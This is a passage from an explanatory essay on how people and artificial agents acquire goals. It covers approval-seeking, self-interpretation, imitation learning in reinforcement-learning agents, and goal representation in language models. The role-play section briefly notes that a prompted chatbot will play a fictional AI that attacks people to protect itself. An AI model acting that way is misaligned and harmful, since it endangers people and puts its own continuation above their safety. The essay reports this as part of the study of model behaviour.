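Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about motivation in the brain, explains shared desires without a special process for copying them. He thinks evolution gave people a few innate social drives, including one that makes it rewarding to believe that others approve of us, especially people we admire. A girl who admires a skateboarder might learn a trick, imagine how impressed the skateboarder would be, and feel proud. That pride is a reward she can get even when she is alone, because imagining the approval is enough. After enough of these rewards, she may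 enjoy skateboarding for its own sake.

In Rigoli's list of simpler explanations, someone who imitates for social reasons gains no new end, because they are still after approval. But Byrnes's account shows how they could gain one. A wish for approval could first make skateboarding attractive, and skateboarding could later become an end through ordinary learning from reward. Rigoli already accepts both parts of this explanation, since *Cultural Incentive Learning*, which applies the same framework to the values people acquire from their culture, also counts social motives among the innate ones. So even if the girl still wants to skateboard when alone and no longer cares what the skateboarder thinks, that would not show that she acquired this end by imitative incentive learning.

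Byrnes's account requires some reward for a new goal to form, even if it is only imagined approval, while imitative incentive learning requires only that the observer sees what someone else is trying to get. The disc experiments don't clearly favour either account, because a child who grabs another child's discs is unlikely to win that child's approval but might hope to look equally successful.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having children watch an admired older child who collects discs and openly dislikes it when anyone else does. If observers want discs mainly because they expect approval, the older child's dislike should put them off. If they adopt a goal just by seeing someone pursue it, they should still want the discs, though they might wait until the older child has gone before picking one up.

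## Do people get intentions by interpreting themselves?

Someone who helps a neighbour move house for no particular reason may later conclude that they care about the neighbour and start to go out of their way to help. Here the goal came after the behaviour. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) suggested in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* that people acquire many of their goals this way. They interpret their past behaviour as if a coherent agent had been trying to achieve something, then adopt whatever that agent would have wanted.

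The coherent agent is a fiction, because the behaviour may have come from reflexes, habits or copying. But once the person adopts the goal, it produces new behaviour, which the person can interpret too. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could explain how people get abstract goals that, as Pope and Turner also argued, genes cannot specify directly. Evolution would only have had to produce simple reactions and a tendency to make sense of them.

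In one of his better examples, someone who has spent years earning money might take that effort as a sign that money matters in itself. Fear of death is another. People avoid pain, illness, being lost and being alone, and death resembles an extreme version of all of these, so a person might conclude that they have been trying to avoid death all along. He also mentions a study in which people were much more likely to put a big, ugly sign in their front garden if they had earlier been asked to display a small one with a similar message. They may have decided the cause was important to them because they had already done something for it.

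People might interpret their parents and leaders the same way. In an example Benson-Tilsen takes from the psychologist Jordan Peterson, a toddler reaches for a glass sculpture, and her mother grabs her hand and tells her never to touch it. The girl might infer that keeping the sculpture intact matters more than exploring, and come to value it herself.

All of these cases have other explanations. Money could become an end through conditioned reinforcement, and the girl may only want to avoid being told off. Doing something for a good cause also sometimes has the opposite effect and makes people feel free to act against it.

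### Which goal fits the behaviour?

Infants pay special attention to snakes without seeming afraid of them, yet many adults say they fear snakes. Perhaps children notice that they keep looking at snakes and conclude that snakes are dangerous, though Benson-Tilsen points out that they could just as well conclude that snakes are good to eat. Infants also stare at faces, and few people grow up afraid of them. Benson-Tilsen admits that the process needs a criterion for choosing between interpretations, and does not supply one.

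Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, had already proposed a similar process with a possible criterion. In one of his examples, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant then constructs a reason for pulling back, either a belief that heights are dangerous or a desire to avoid them. Either would be useful, because evolution shaped the instinct to keep infants alive. But only the desire would be a new end, because the belief would instead change the infant's transition function, its model of what its actions lead to.

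To decide which beliefs and desires explain an action, Cushman uses Bayes' rule:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs).

The first term on the right is the probability that a rational agent with those desires and beliefs would act this way. The second, called the prior, is how plausible those desires and beliefs were before the action. Suppose a woman flinches from a snake. She would be very likely to flinch if she believed that snakes bite, and just as likely to if she believed that they fire crossbows. If the prior was one in ten for the first belief and one in a million for the second, the first is still 100,000 times as likely after she flinches.

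This rules out silly interpretations, but it doesn't explain why children would decide that snakes are dangerous rather than tasty. A child might stare at a dangerous animal or a tasty one, so the interpretation depends almost entirely on the prior. For beliefs, the prior can come from what someone already knows about the world, such as that animals don't use weapons. It is much harder to say what makes one end more plausible than another for a child who has few ends so far.

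Cushman also applies the process to other people. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who follows the taboo without knowing why might infer from her own behaviour, or from other women's, that the seafood is dangerous. She could then work out that she should not feed it to her baby. *Heroes of our own story*, a commentary on Cushman's paper, objects that people rationalize their own actions differently from other people's, which makes it less likely that one process covers both.

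### How a slight preference could grow

A made-up example, which comes from neither Benson-Tilsen nor Cushman, shows what has to happen for self-interpretation to strengthen a goal. An agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and out of habit it picks A 60% of the time. It then asks what rewards would explain this. Like the Bayesian model that passed the infant tests, it assumes that the probability of each choice is proportional to

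e^(β × reward),

where β is how sensitive the agent is to reward. If β is 1, picking A 60% of the time implies that A is worth more than B by

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The agent adopts this difference as its own reward function. If it acts on it with β still at 1, it picks A 60% of the time, as before. If it instead pursues its goal more consistently, with β at 2, it picks A 69% of the time. If it then interprets this new behaviour the same way as the old, it infers a difference of 0.81 and picks A 84% of the time. After another round, it picks A 96% of the time.

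Interpretation alone therefore does not change how often the agent picks A. The extra push towards consistency raises that rate, and the rate keeps rising only if the agent overlooks the push when it interprets itself. If it remembered that its β was already 2, it would infer a difference of 0.405 again and stay at 69%.

The preference can also arise by chance. An agent that doesn't care either way might happen to pick A in six of its first ten choices, infer the same difference of 0.405, and drift towards A. With slightly different luck, it would have drifted towards B. So if people work like this, changing what they believe they chose should change what they want.

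### Learning what you like from what you do

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a closely related idea, self-perception theory, in the 1960s. He argued that people often have no direct access to their own attitudes and have to infer them from their behaviour, as an observer would.

Bem was reinterpreting a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people do a very boring task, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 came to believe that the task really was enjoyable, while those who got $20 still thought it was boring. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant feeling that people get when their actions and attitudes clash. The people who got $20 had a good reason for what they said, but the others had to change their minds to get rid of the feeling. Bem thought the result could be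 explained without an unpleasant feeling. If we heard someone praise a task for only $1, we would assume they liked it, and he thought the participants drew the same conclusion about themselves.

Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in 1974 by giving people a dummy pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. People who had been told the pill would make them tense did not change their views, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This counts against Bem, since the pill should have made no difference if people were only inferring their views from their behaviour. In 1977, Zanna, Cooper and Russell Fazio found that Bem's explanation worked better when people argued for a position close to their own. So people may infer their attitudes from their behaviour mainly when it doesn't seriously conflict with what they already think.

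Cushman raises a second problem with Bem's theory, which says that people change only their opinion of what they want. But after choosing between two products they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, people rate the chosen one higher and also choose it more often later. Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis depends on this kind of change, because people have to adopt the goals they read into their behaviour.

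An ordinary choice can also reveal an existing preference, so a later preference for the toaster doesn't show that choosing it had any effect. Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by tricking people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. People who thought they had chosen Greece over Thailand came to like Greece more, and vice versa. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because a choice that never happened can't have revealed an existing preference.

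Other results suggest that the process may be simpler than self-interpretation. Cushman cites studies in which people's preferences changed even when they could not remember what they had chosen, and others that found the effect in monkeys. Someone who has forgotten a choice cannot look back and interpret it, although they might have interpreted it when they made it.

### Telling children that they are tidy

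Some evidence comes from experiments in which an adult interprets a child's behaviour. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, describes a 1975 experiment in which adults repeatedly told some schoolchildren that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. The first group littered much less, and the improvement lasted. The second group improved only moderately and was soon littering as much as children who had heard neither message.

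Telling children what they are like can also be a compliment, so in 1980 Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared its effects with those of praise. They got children to give poor children some of the marbles they had won. They then praised some of the children, told others that they obviously liked to help people, and made no comment to the rest. Among eight-year-olds, both kinds of comment increased later gifts of marbles, but only the children who had been told they liked helping also gave away more of their coloured pencils. Those children seemed to have taken on a general goal of helping, while the praised children seemed to have learned only to donate marbles.

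Neither comment affected children of five and six, and both worked equally well on ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler suggested that the youngest children did not understand descriptions of character, and that the oldest could work out for themselves that they were helpful. If so, young children cannot get their first goals by interpreting themselves. Perhaps the eight-year-olds just enjoyed being thought of as helpful.

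Daniel Wegner, Robin Vallacher and colleagues found something similar in adults in 1986. They had people do a dull clerical task, then gave them a questionnaire suggesting that they had been either helping the experimenter or earning extra credit. People who had been thinking of the task as little more than making marks on paper tended to accept the suggestion. When another person later asked what kind of study they would like to take part in, they preferred one that matched it. Everyone had done the same task, so the difference in preferences came from how they had interpreted it. But most students presumably cared about both helping and grades already, and the questionnaire may have reminded them of one or the other.

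These studies make it fairly likely that interpreting past behaviour affects which goals people pursue, but none of them shows that it creates a new end. Benson-Tilsen suggests checking whether people keep pursuing a goal when nobody is watching, since someone who only wanted to look consistent would have less reason to. Experimenters could also give people a false record of their choices, wait until they have acted on it, and then reveal that it was false. People who had only concluded from the record that they had a goal should then drop it, while people who had adopted the goal as an end should keep it.

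A reader of the essay proposed looking for complex goals that people could not have inferred from their own past or copied from anyone else. One suggested example was Christopher Thomas Knight, who went to live alone in the Maine woods and stayed for decades. Courtship seemed a weaker example because people see others doing it. Benson-Tilsen replied that even a first courtship might come from noticing that one likes being near someone, though he called this a poor explanation. If any small instinct can count as the behaviour that someone interpreted, it is hard to imagine a goal that would refute the hypothesis.

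### Doing what you expect to do

The philosopher David Velleman uses the same experiments to explain intentions. He believes that people want to understand themselves, and that they can do this either by explaining what they have done, as Bem's participants did, or by doing what they already expect themselves to do. Someone in an office who thinks "I'm leaving now" then has a reason to leave, because staying would make their own behaviour puzzling. Velleman argues that an intention is this kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

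On this account, an intention does not create a new goal. Velleman accepts that thinking "I'm leaving" can tip the balance between motives a person already has, but won't make them leave if they have no wish to. The account might still help explain why people stick to their plans.

In a 2007 paper, Velleman suggested that intentions have no purpose of their own. On his account, evolution made people curious about their surroundings and able to see themselves as part of them. A creature with both traits will be curious about its own behaviour, and intentions follow as a by-product. Pacherie (2015), in *Conscious Intentions*, objects that curiosity and self-awareness must have been useful too, since evolution would hardly have favoured self-knowledge that never affected what anyone did.

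If Velleman is right, people should try to confirm even an unflattering view of themselves. He takes this idea from the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who thought that some children keep misspelling words because they see themselves as bad spellers. In 1962 Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith gave people a test with made-up scores, then let them redo the last part. People who had scored badly until that part and then scored well on it changed more of their answers than people who had scored badly throughout. They seemed to prefer failing consistently. But later attempts to repeat this result have succeeded only some of the time, so the evidence for such a motive is shaky.

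If young children kept to plans before they showed any sign of thinking about themselves, that would also count against Velleman. In *The Will*, Carruthers treats intentions as a basic kind of mental state, which neuroscientists often study as memory for things a person still has to do. A child could have this kind of memory without wanting to understand itself.

### Intentions that other people can use

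Pacherie thinks that conscious intentions are useful mainly because they help people act together. One reason is that people control much of their movement without being aware of it. In one experiment, volunteers reached for a target that sometimes jumped, and their hands began to correct course more than 300 milliseconds before the volunteers reported noticing the jump. In another, volunteers had to stop if the target jumped, but their hands went on correcting for about 200 milliseconds. People needed conscious control to adjust only when two targets swapped colours.

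Two people working together need more than this. Pacherie describes a pair assembling a television stand from a kit. They kept asking each other which part came next and whether a piece would fit, and waited for an answer before going on. To tell a partner what you are about to do, you have to know it yourself. Your intention must also be a reliable guide to what you will do, or your partner cannot plan around it.

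This would give people a good reason to interpret themselves as Benson-Tilsen suggests. Someone who reads a goal into their past behaviour and then sticks to it is easier to predict, even if they didn't have that goal before.

Pacherie calls her account a "creation myth", because claims about why intentions evolved may be impossible to verify, and she is not sure whether they evolved for cooperation or as a by-product of something else. Evidence that animals with almost no social life form conscious intentions would count against her account of their origin, but nobody has a good way to look for it. Her claim about what conscious intentions do now is easier to test. Experimenters could give pairs of people an unfamiliar task and prevent them from communicating their intentions. If they coordinated as well as pairs who could communicate, conscious intentions would matter less than she thinks.

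### From other people to oneself

In *Open Minds* (2012), the German psychologist Wolfgang Prinz argues that people first learn to see others as agents and then apply the same idea to themselves, which reverses the usual order. Other people act as a kind of mirror. When a parent copies a baby's movements or responds to them as if they had a purpose, the baby can see its own behaviour from outside.

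The experiments with sticky mittens pose a problem for Prinz's view, because three-month-olds who practised getting toys for themselves became better at seeing the goal of someone else's reach. But he could reply that a baby can act for a result without thinking of itself as an agent. A better test would compare babies whose parents often copy and respond to them with babies whose parents rarely do. If both groups came to understand themselves as agents at the same age, the social mirror would be unnecessary.

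The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children's higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within the child. He gave pointing as an example. A baby reaches for something too far away, and its mother sees the outstretched hand and fetches the thing. After this happens many times, the baby starts to stretch out its hand as a signal to her. Her responses turned the movement into a gesture, though the baby must already have wanted the object.

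Vygotsky explained self-control in a similar way. In his account, adults first direct a child's actions with words. Children then give themselves instructions aloud, especially when a task is difficult, and finally do so silently. The eight-year-olds who heard that they liked to help may have gone through something similar, since an adult supplied the interpretation and the children then acted on it. Deaf children whose parents do not sign could provide a test, because they often learn a full language late. If they learned to plan and control their actions as early as deaf children who had signed from birth, that would count against his account.

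Michael Tomasello, an American psychologist, emphasizes doing things together more. He argues that humans have a special ability and desire to form shared goals, which he calls shared intentionality. In a 2006 study he ran with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen, an adult stopped taking part halfway through a joint task or game. Children of 18 and 24 months often tried to get the adult to start again, but three young chimpanzees never did. This suggests that the children saw the activity as shared, though they may just have learned that adults are good at getting games going.

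Chimpanzees pursue goals of their own, so shared activity can't be what creates goals. It might still explain the commitment that Bratman thinks distinguishes an intention from a desire. A child who gives up on a shared task lets down a partner, who may complain, and the child might later learn to hold itself to its own plans in the same way. If Tomasello is right, children should keep to joint plans before they reliably keep to solitary ones. Evidence that children reliably keep to solitary plans first, or that chimpanzees stick to their own plans as firmly as children do, would count against his view.

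## What do artificial agents learn from watching others?

Researchers control an artificial agent's whole history, so they can check what it learned from watching others more directly than they can with a child. It may have learned to do or predict something new. It may have found a new means to a reward it already pursued. Or it may have acquired a new end, as Rigoli thinks people do when they see someone else pursue something.

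### When someone moves the cup

In a hypothetical example, a demonstrator starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid, takes three steps to the right and reaches a cup. Someone then moves the cup to the top left corner, and a learner that has seen the demonstration starts from the bottom left.

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstration as three examples, each pairing a square with a step to the right. Training adjusts the learner's policy π to reduce the average of

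−ln π(demonstrator's action | situation),

which is zero when the policy gives the demonstrator's actions a probability of 1. If the learner's only input is its own position, moving the cup makes no difference, and it walks to the square where the cup used to be. If it can also see the cup, none of its examples cover the new situation, and it might do anything.

Cloned policies are fragile even when everything in the environment stays where it was, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Observation*. One wrong step can put the learner in a square the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow. If it makes a mistake on 5% of steps, its chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More demonstrations help, but they can be expensive to collect.

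A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning might suppose that each step loses 1 point and reaching the cup gains 10. The direct route then scores 10 − 3 = 7, and any detour scores at most 5, which would explain the walk. But the walk fits equally well if the demonstrator gets 10 points for reaching the fourth square in the bottom row, with or without a cup. It also fits if nothing gains or loses points, because every route is then equally good. We can discount this last possibility, because someone choosing directions at random would take those three steps only once in 64 attempts. We still can't tell from the demonstration whether the demonstrator wanted the cup or the square.

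Once the cup has moved, a learner that inferred a reward for the cup walks four steps up and gets it, while one that inferred a reward for the square goes to the same empty square as the clone. A second demonstration with the cup somewhere else would show which reward is correct.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes cloning as learning how an expert behaves and reward inference as trying to infer why. The programmer usually also gives the learner the inferred reward as its own. The learner then gets a new goal from watching, much as in imitative incentive learning, but only because the programmer decided that it should adopt whatever goal the demonstrator had.

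Other methods reward the learner for resembling the demonstrator. In one version that Burnwal and colleagues describe, the reward for taking an action in a given situation is

ln(how often the expert does this / how often the learner does this).

If the expert does something 10% of the time and the learner does it 5% of the time, the learner gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward falls to zero once the two rates match. Here the designer has made copying itself the goal, and the cup need not matter.

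A program can also predict what someone will do without taking on their goal. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) trained a network on overhead pictures of a robot that drove to green circles. Given a new scene, the network drew the path the robot would take, and succeeded 98.5% of the time across four kinds of behaviour. In one, the robot stayed still if an obstacle hid the circle from it. Nobody labelled the circles as goals. The network learned to predict the robot, but it only produced pictures, so there is no reason to think it wanted to reach a circle.

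### Copying with a reward of one's own

Reward inference takes a lot of computation, and a learner with its own rewards may not need it. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners on a 10-by-10 grid with walls. Three squares gave rewards of about 25, 50 and 75, and each step without a reward carried a penalty of 1. The learners spent ten rounds with an expert and then ten without the expert.

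The researchers tried two simple ways of copying. Some learners were biased towards stepping closer to the expert. Others added a bonus to the stored value of the action the expert took in each square, much like the value shaping that Najar and colleagues found in people. Each type had a model-free version and a version that learned a map of the board and used it to plan.

While the expert was there, all four kinds of copier did better than the best solitary learner. After it left, the model-free followers did worse than model-free learners that had never seen an expert, because they had kept to the expert's routes and had learned little about the rest of the board. The followers with a map kept improving and eventually outperformed the learners that used bonuses. In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the values of two reward squares when the expert left. Most learners did worse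 at first, but all those with maps recovered.

This is good evidence that an agent that copies others can become flexible without working out what anyone wants, as long as it also learns how its world works. Keßler and colleagues did not test a learner that inferred the expert's goals, so their results don't show how much that would have helped.

Copying gave these learners better maps and better ways to get the rewards they already sought. Even the bonuses did not give them new goals, because the value a learner stores for a useless step falls again once it takes that step without the expert and gains nothing.

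### Following a teacher who knows the way

Keßler's team programmed their learners to copy. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent would learn from a teacher without being programmed to copy it. Their agent moved around two rooms and got a reward for reaching a goal, which could be in any of eight corners. In some versions, it shared the rooms with a teacher that knew where the goal was, but it got no reward for following or imitating the teacher.

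The teacher made no difference when the agent could see the goal. When the goal was hidden, agents with and without a teacher did about equally well at first, but then those with a teacher began to use the teacher and reached the goal in fewer steps. This advantage was larger with more rooms. In the largest layout, agents without a teacher sometimes never found the hidden goal.

The researchers then limited the agent's view to its immediate surroundings, so that it had to keep the teacher in sight. The agent learned to get close to the teacher and follow it to the goal. This worked even in a nine-room layout the agent had never seen. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the agent mostly waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear. It had been through these rooms many times without learning its way around, because it had never needed to. The researchers fixed this by hiding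 the teacher, at first 25% of the time and eventually always. The agent could then find the goal by itself.

Their most informative experiment used two fruits that looked the same to the agent. One gave the agent a point and took a point from the teacher, and the other did the reverse. Only the teacher knew which was which. An agent with memory learned to watch which fruit the teacher headed for and take the other one.

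The agent used the teacher's choice as a clue about where its own reward was. If it had been copying movements or adopting the teacher's goal, it would have gone for the same fruit as the teacher. In the earlier experiments, the agent therefore probably also followed the teacher only as a means to its own reward, which looked like imitation because both agents were rewarded in the same place.

### When ordinary reward is not enough

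Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied experts that were better at the task but, unlike Borsa's teacher, had no information hidden from the learner. In their game, an agent has to repeatedly visit three identical tiles in the right order. The first tile always earns a point. After that, each correct tile earns another point and each wrong one deducts 1.5.

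After the first tile, the agent has to guess which of the other two comes next, and a guess is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

on average. Guessing pays only if the agent can then use what it learned to keep going round in the right order. Agents that trained alone never got this far. They learned to stop after one tile, and so did ordinary reinforcement learning agents that trained alongside experts.

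Ndousse and colleagues explain this failure with the example of an agent that sees an expert open a locked door. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the change to the policy is a sum in which every term is multiplied by the reward the agent itself later receives. If it receives nothing, the sum is zero, and seeing the door open doesn't change its policy. The tile game is slightly different because every agent could get at least one point, but there, too, an agent got no extra reward for noticing what the expert did.

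The researchers therefore gave the agents a second task during training: predicting what they would see next. To do this well, an agent has to anticipate where the expert will go. The agents still got no reward for copying. Most agents trained this way did better than the experts. They waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for its mistakes, and then followed. Another group had to reproduce what they were currently seeing instead, which also helped, but not as much.

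The agents could apply what they had learned in other environments. In a game with four tiles and in two sets of walled rooms, each with new experts, they did better than agents that had trained alone. They also beat imitation learners, which had trained on the experts' actual observations and actions.

These agents also came to depend on having other agents present. After about 500,000 rounds, one of them was getting worse at playing alone. When the researchers had it spend 75% of its later training alone, it stayed good at playing both alone and with others, and it played better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

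So the agents learned to use other agents as guides, which helped them earn more points, but what they were rewarded for did not change. They learned this only because mistakes were penalized. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong tiles, the agents did not learn to rely on experts.

### Remembering one demonstration

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) moved this game into a three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres to visit in order. The order changed every time, so an agent could not memorize it during training. The researchers wanted an agent that could see the route once and keep following it after the demonstrator left.

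They measured this with a score for cultural transmission,

½ × (full − solo)/expert + ½ × (half − solo)/expert,

where "expert" is the number of points the expert earns. The other three terms are the agent's points when the expert stays throughout, leaves halfway or is never there. Suppose the expert earns 20 points and the agent earns none alone. If it follows perfectly but remembers nothing, it earns 20 with the expert there throughout and 10 if the expert leaves halfway, for a score of 0.75. If it also remembers the route perfectly, it earns 20 both times and scores 1. An agent that does equally well without the expert scores 0.

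In a simple version with four spheres, the score rose to 0.75 during training as the agents learned to follow the expert, and then towards 1 as they learned to remember. Later it fell back towards 0 while the agents' points continued to rise, because they had learned to find the order themselves by trial and error. Agents trained without an expert never learned to do this.

The researchers then removed parts of the training to see which were necessary. Agents earned nothing if they had no memory, no expert to watch, or no extra task of predicting the expert's position. The expert also had to disappear at random during training. Otherwise, the agents followed it well but stopped scoring as soon as it left. Agents trained with a disappearing expert kept going for several times as long as the demonstration had lasted. They could also learn from a human player, though the researchers tested only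 one, from their own team.

To check that the agents learned the route from the demonstrator, the researchers let them visit the spheres in either direction for the same points. In 1,000 trials, every circuit an agent completed went in the direction it had seen. But if the demonstrator took a wrong route, the agent copied that too, and kept copying it after the demonstrator had left, even though it lost points for mistakes.

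The last result makes these agents harder to classify than Borsa's. The agents gained a skill, and during training copying was a means to earning points. But the experts they trained with were nearly always right, so "earn points" and "do what the expert did" led to the same behaviour, just as "get the coin" and "run right" did for the agents in CoinRun. When the two goals required different behaviour, the agents copied the expert. They may have acquired copying as an end, but a habit of repeating the route they had just seen would produce the same behaviour.

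It is also unclear whether the agents remembered a path through space or the order of the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves, like moving the cup on the grid. An agent that remembered only the path would then walk to the wrong places.

A later study, *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025), found no transmission in a richer world, a game resembling Minecraft in which agents earn points for 22 achievements such as collecting coal or making a pickaxe. The transmission score was −0.06 with ordinary training and −0.01 with the extra task from Ndousse's study, and neither differed reliably from zero.

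Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not good enough for such worlds. They may be right, but their experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because the expert averaged 15.84 achievements and agents that could not see it already averaged 15.44. Even if watching the expert had made agents just as good, the score would have been only about 0.03. A fairer test would use achievements that the expert can reach but an agent alone rarely does.

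The agents did also benefit from each other by using crafting tables that others had built. When four of them learned together, another agent had built the table in more than 90% of the cases where an agent used one. An agent could use a table that was already there without learning anything from its builder.

### One network for acting and watching

None of these agents had to represent what the other agent was trying to do. Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference*, built a network that represents this and uses the same knowledge to plan its own actions. At every moment, it uses the same hidden variables to predict what it will sense and which goal the current movement will achieve.

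To plan, the network takes a goal from the experimenter and adjusts the hidden variables until the goal it predicts matches. It also predicts sensations, including the positions of its own body, and a controller moves the body to those positions. To work out someone else's goal, the network adjusts the hidden variables until its predictions match what it has seen, then reads off the goal it predicts.

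The researchers first tested this on a simulated robot with an obstacle in front of it. The robot's network learned from 25 examples of going round the obstacle to a point on the far side and two of circling the obstacle, one in each direction. When the robot observed someone else's movement, the network initially inferred that the goal was a point on the far side, because that was the most common goal in its training. A circling movement looked much the same for the first 22 steps. The network's predictions then began to fail, and after a while it switched to the right goal.

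The agent did not expect efficient action by default, whereas one-year-olds seem to. When it had learned both a short and a long route to similar places, it planned the short one only about half the time. This share rose to over 90% once the researchers added a penalty for travel time.

They also taught a humanoid robot to pick up a cylinder and either place it on a platform or swing it up and down. A person then moved the cylinder as the robot would have, five times for each goal. The robot identified all five swings but only three of the five placements. It recognized the person's goals through its own experience, much as Meltzoff thinks infants do, so the person's movements had to match its own quite closely. It might not do well with someone who moved differently.

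The robot learned to recognize goals but gained no new goals of its own to pursue. It had learned both goals from labelled examples, and it pursued whichever one the experimenter chose. The researchers could easily have passed the inferred goal on to the planner, so that the robot adopted the goal of whoever it was watching, but they would still have decided that it should.

### Rewards for being understood

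Agents may need their own reason to care about what others do. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) suggest that people have an innate drive to understand others and be understood by them. They simulated this drive with two agents that move around a circle and sense only whether they are touching something, which could be the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that moves with the other agent but senses nothing.

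The drive to understand was a form of curiosity that rewarded an agent most when it had been almost certain what it would feel next and was wrong. This drive did not give the agents a lasting preference for each other, because they could also create surprises with the objects and shadows.

The researchers modelled the drive to be understood in several ways. In one, an agent got a reward when its recent pattern of touches resembled one it had just felt passively, or when its own pattern came back to it. In another, it got a reward when its actions and what it later felt became more closely related, in either direction. With both kinds of reward, the agents spent most of their time with each other. This is not very surprising, since a fixed object cannot copy anyone or respond. The term "being understood" also overstates what the rewards measure, which is a statistical relation between movements.

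In another task, only one agent could earn points. At the start of each round, Agent 0 received a signal indicating which half of the circle Agent 1 should be in, and it earned points whenever Agent 1 was there. Agent 1 did not see the signal and earned no points in either half. It cooperated only when the agents also received the social rewards, in which case Agent 0 learned to lead it to the correct half. This worked less well when the agents were rewarded only for influencing each other and not for being influenced.

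Agent 1 went where it could interact with Agent 0 because that interaction was already rewarding. It might seem to have taken on Agent 0's goal, but the correct half changed at random from round to round, so Agent 1 had no reason to value either half in itself. Although this resembles the first stage of Byrnes's skateboarding example, Agent 1 could not have come to value its destination for its own sake in this simulation, because its reward always came from the interaction.

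## Do language models acquire goals by imitating text?

Language models also start with behavioural cloning. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

A language model learns to imitate text by millions of people who wanted different things and often disagreed, whereas the clone in the five-by-five grid imitated one demonstrator, who walked to a cup. Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, by having it imitate good answers and by reinforcing the answers they prefer. If an assistant seems to have goals, they could come from the original text, from this further training, or from both.

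### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can predict text better if it represents what the writer believes and wants. The paper illustrates this with an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believes one set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten things its author believes, and the model gets no label showing who wrote it.

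Suppose A and B are the same size and do not overlap. An author who believes everything picks from A half the time, so if an article opens with a statement from A, its author is twice as likely to be an A-believer as to believe everything. After five statements from A, the ratio is 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The next statement then has about a 98% chance of coming from A, but a model that ignored the author would predict 50%. Training a model to predict the articles therefore rewards it for inferring what each author believes.

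Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, then had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A-believer, 33% fitted a B-believer, and the rest fitted only someone who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify an article's author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-believers, it wrote like an A-believer 89% of the time, so this state influenced what it wrote.

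In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The value of one unit in the network came to reflect whether a reviewer was praising or complaining, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

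A model can represent someone's aim without sharing it, like the network that drew a robot's path to a green circle. But that network only produced pictures. When a language model predicts what a complaining customer would write next, it writes a complaint. If it predicts a command and a computer runs it, the prediction is also an action.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, say that a model doesn't have the goals of whoever it is imitating. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, much like an actor in improvised theatre. Its instructions and the conversation so far suggest a part, and the model continues in it. Science fiction has many AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so with the right prompting a chatbot will play one.

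Shanahan and his co-authors build on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus, which treats the model as a simulator and the characters as things it simulates. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but according to Shanahan and his co-authors, the simulator has none of its own and does not play characters to serve some hidden purpose.

Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits, but if the player regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different one. This looks like a clear case of an agent without an intention in Bratman's sense, since nothing committed it to one object. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot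 could avoid this by writing the object down in private notes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the game is weaker evidence about them.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

There is also evidence that models sometimes choose a word before they write it. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, a model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the second approach planning.

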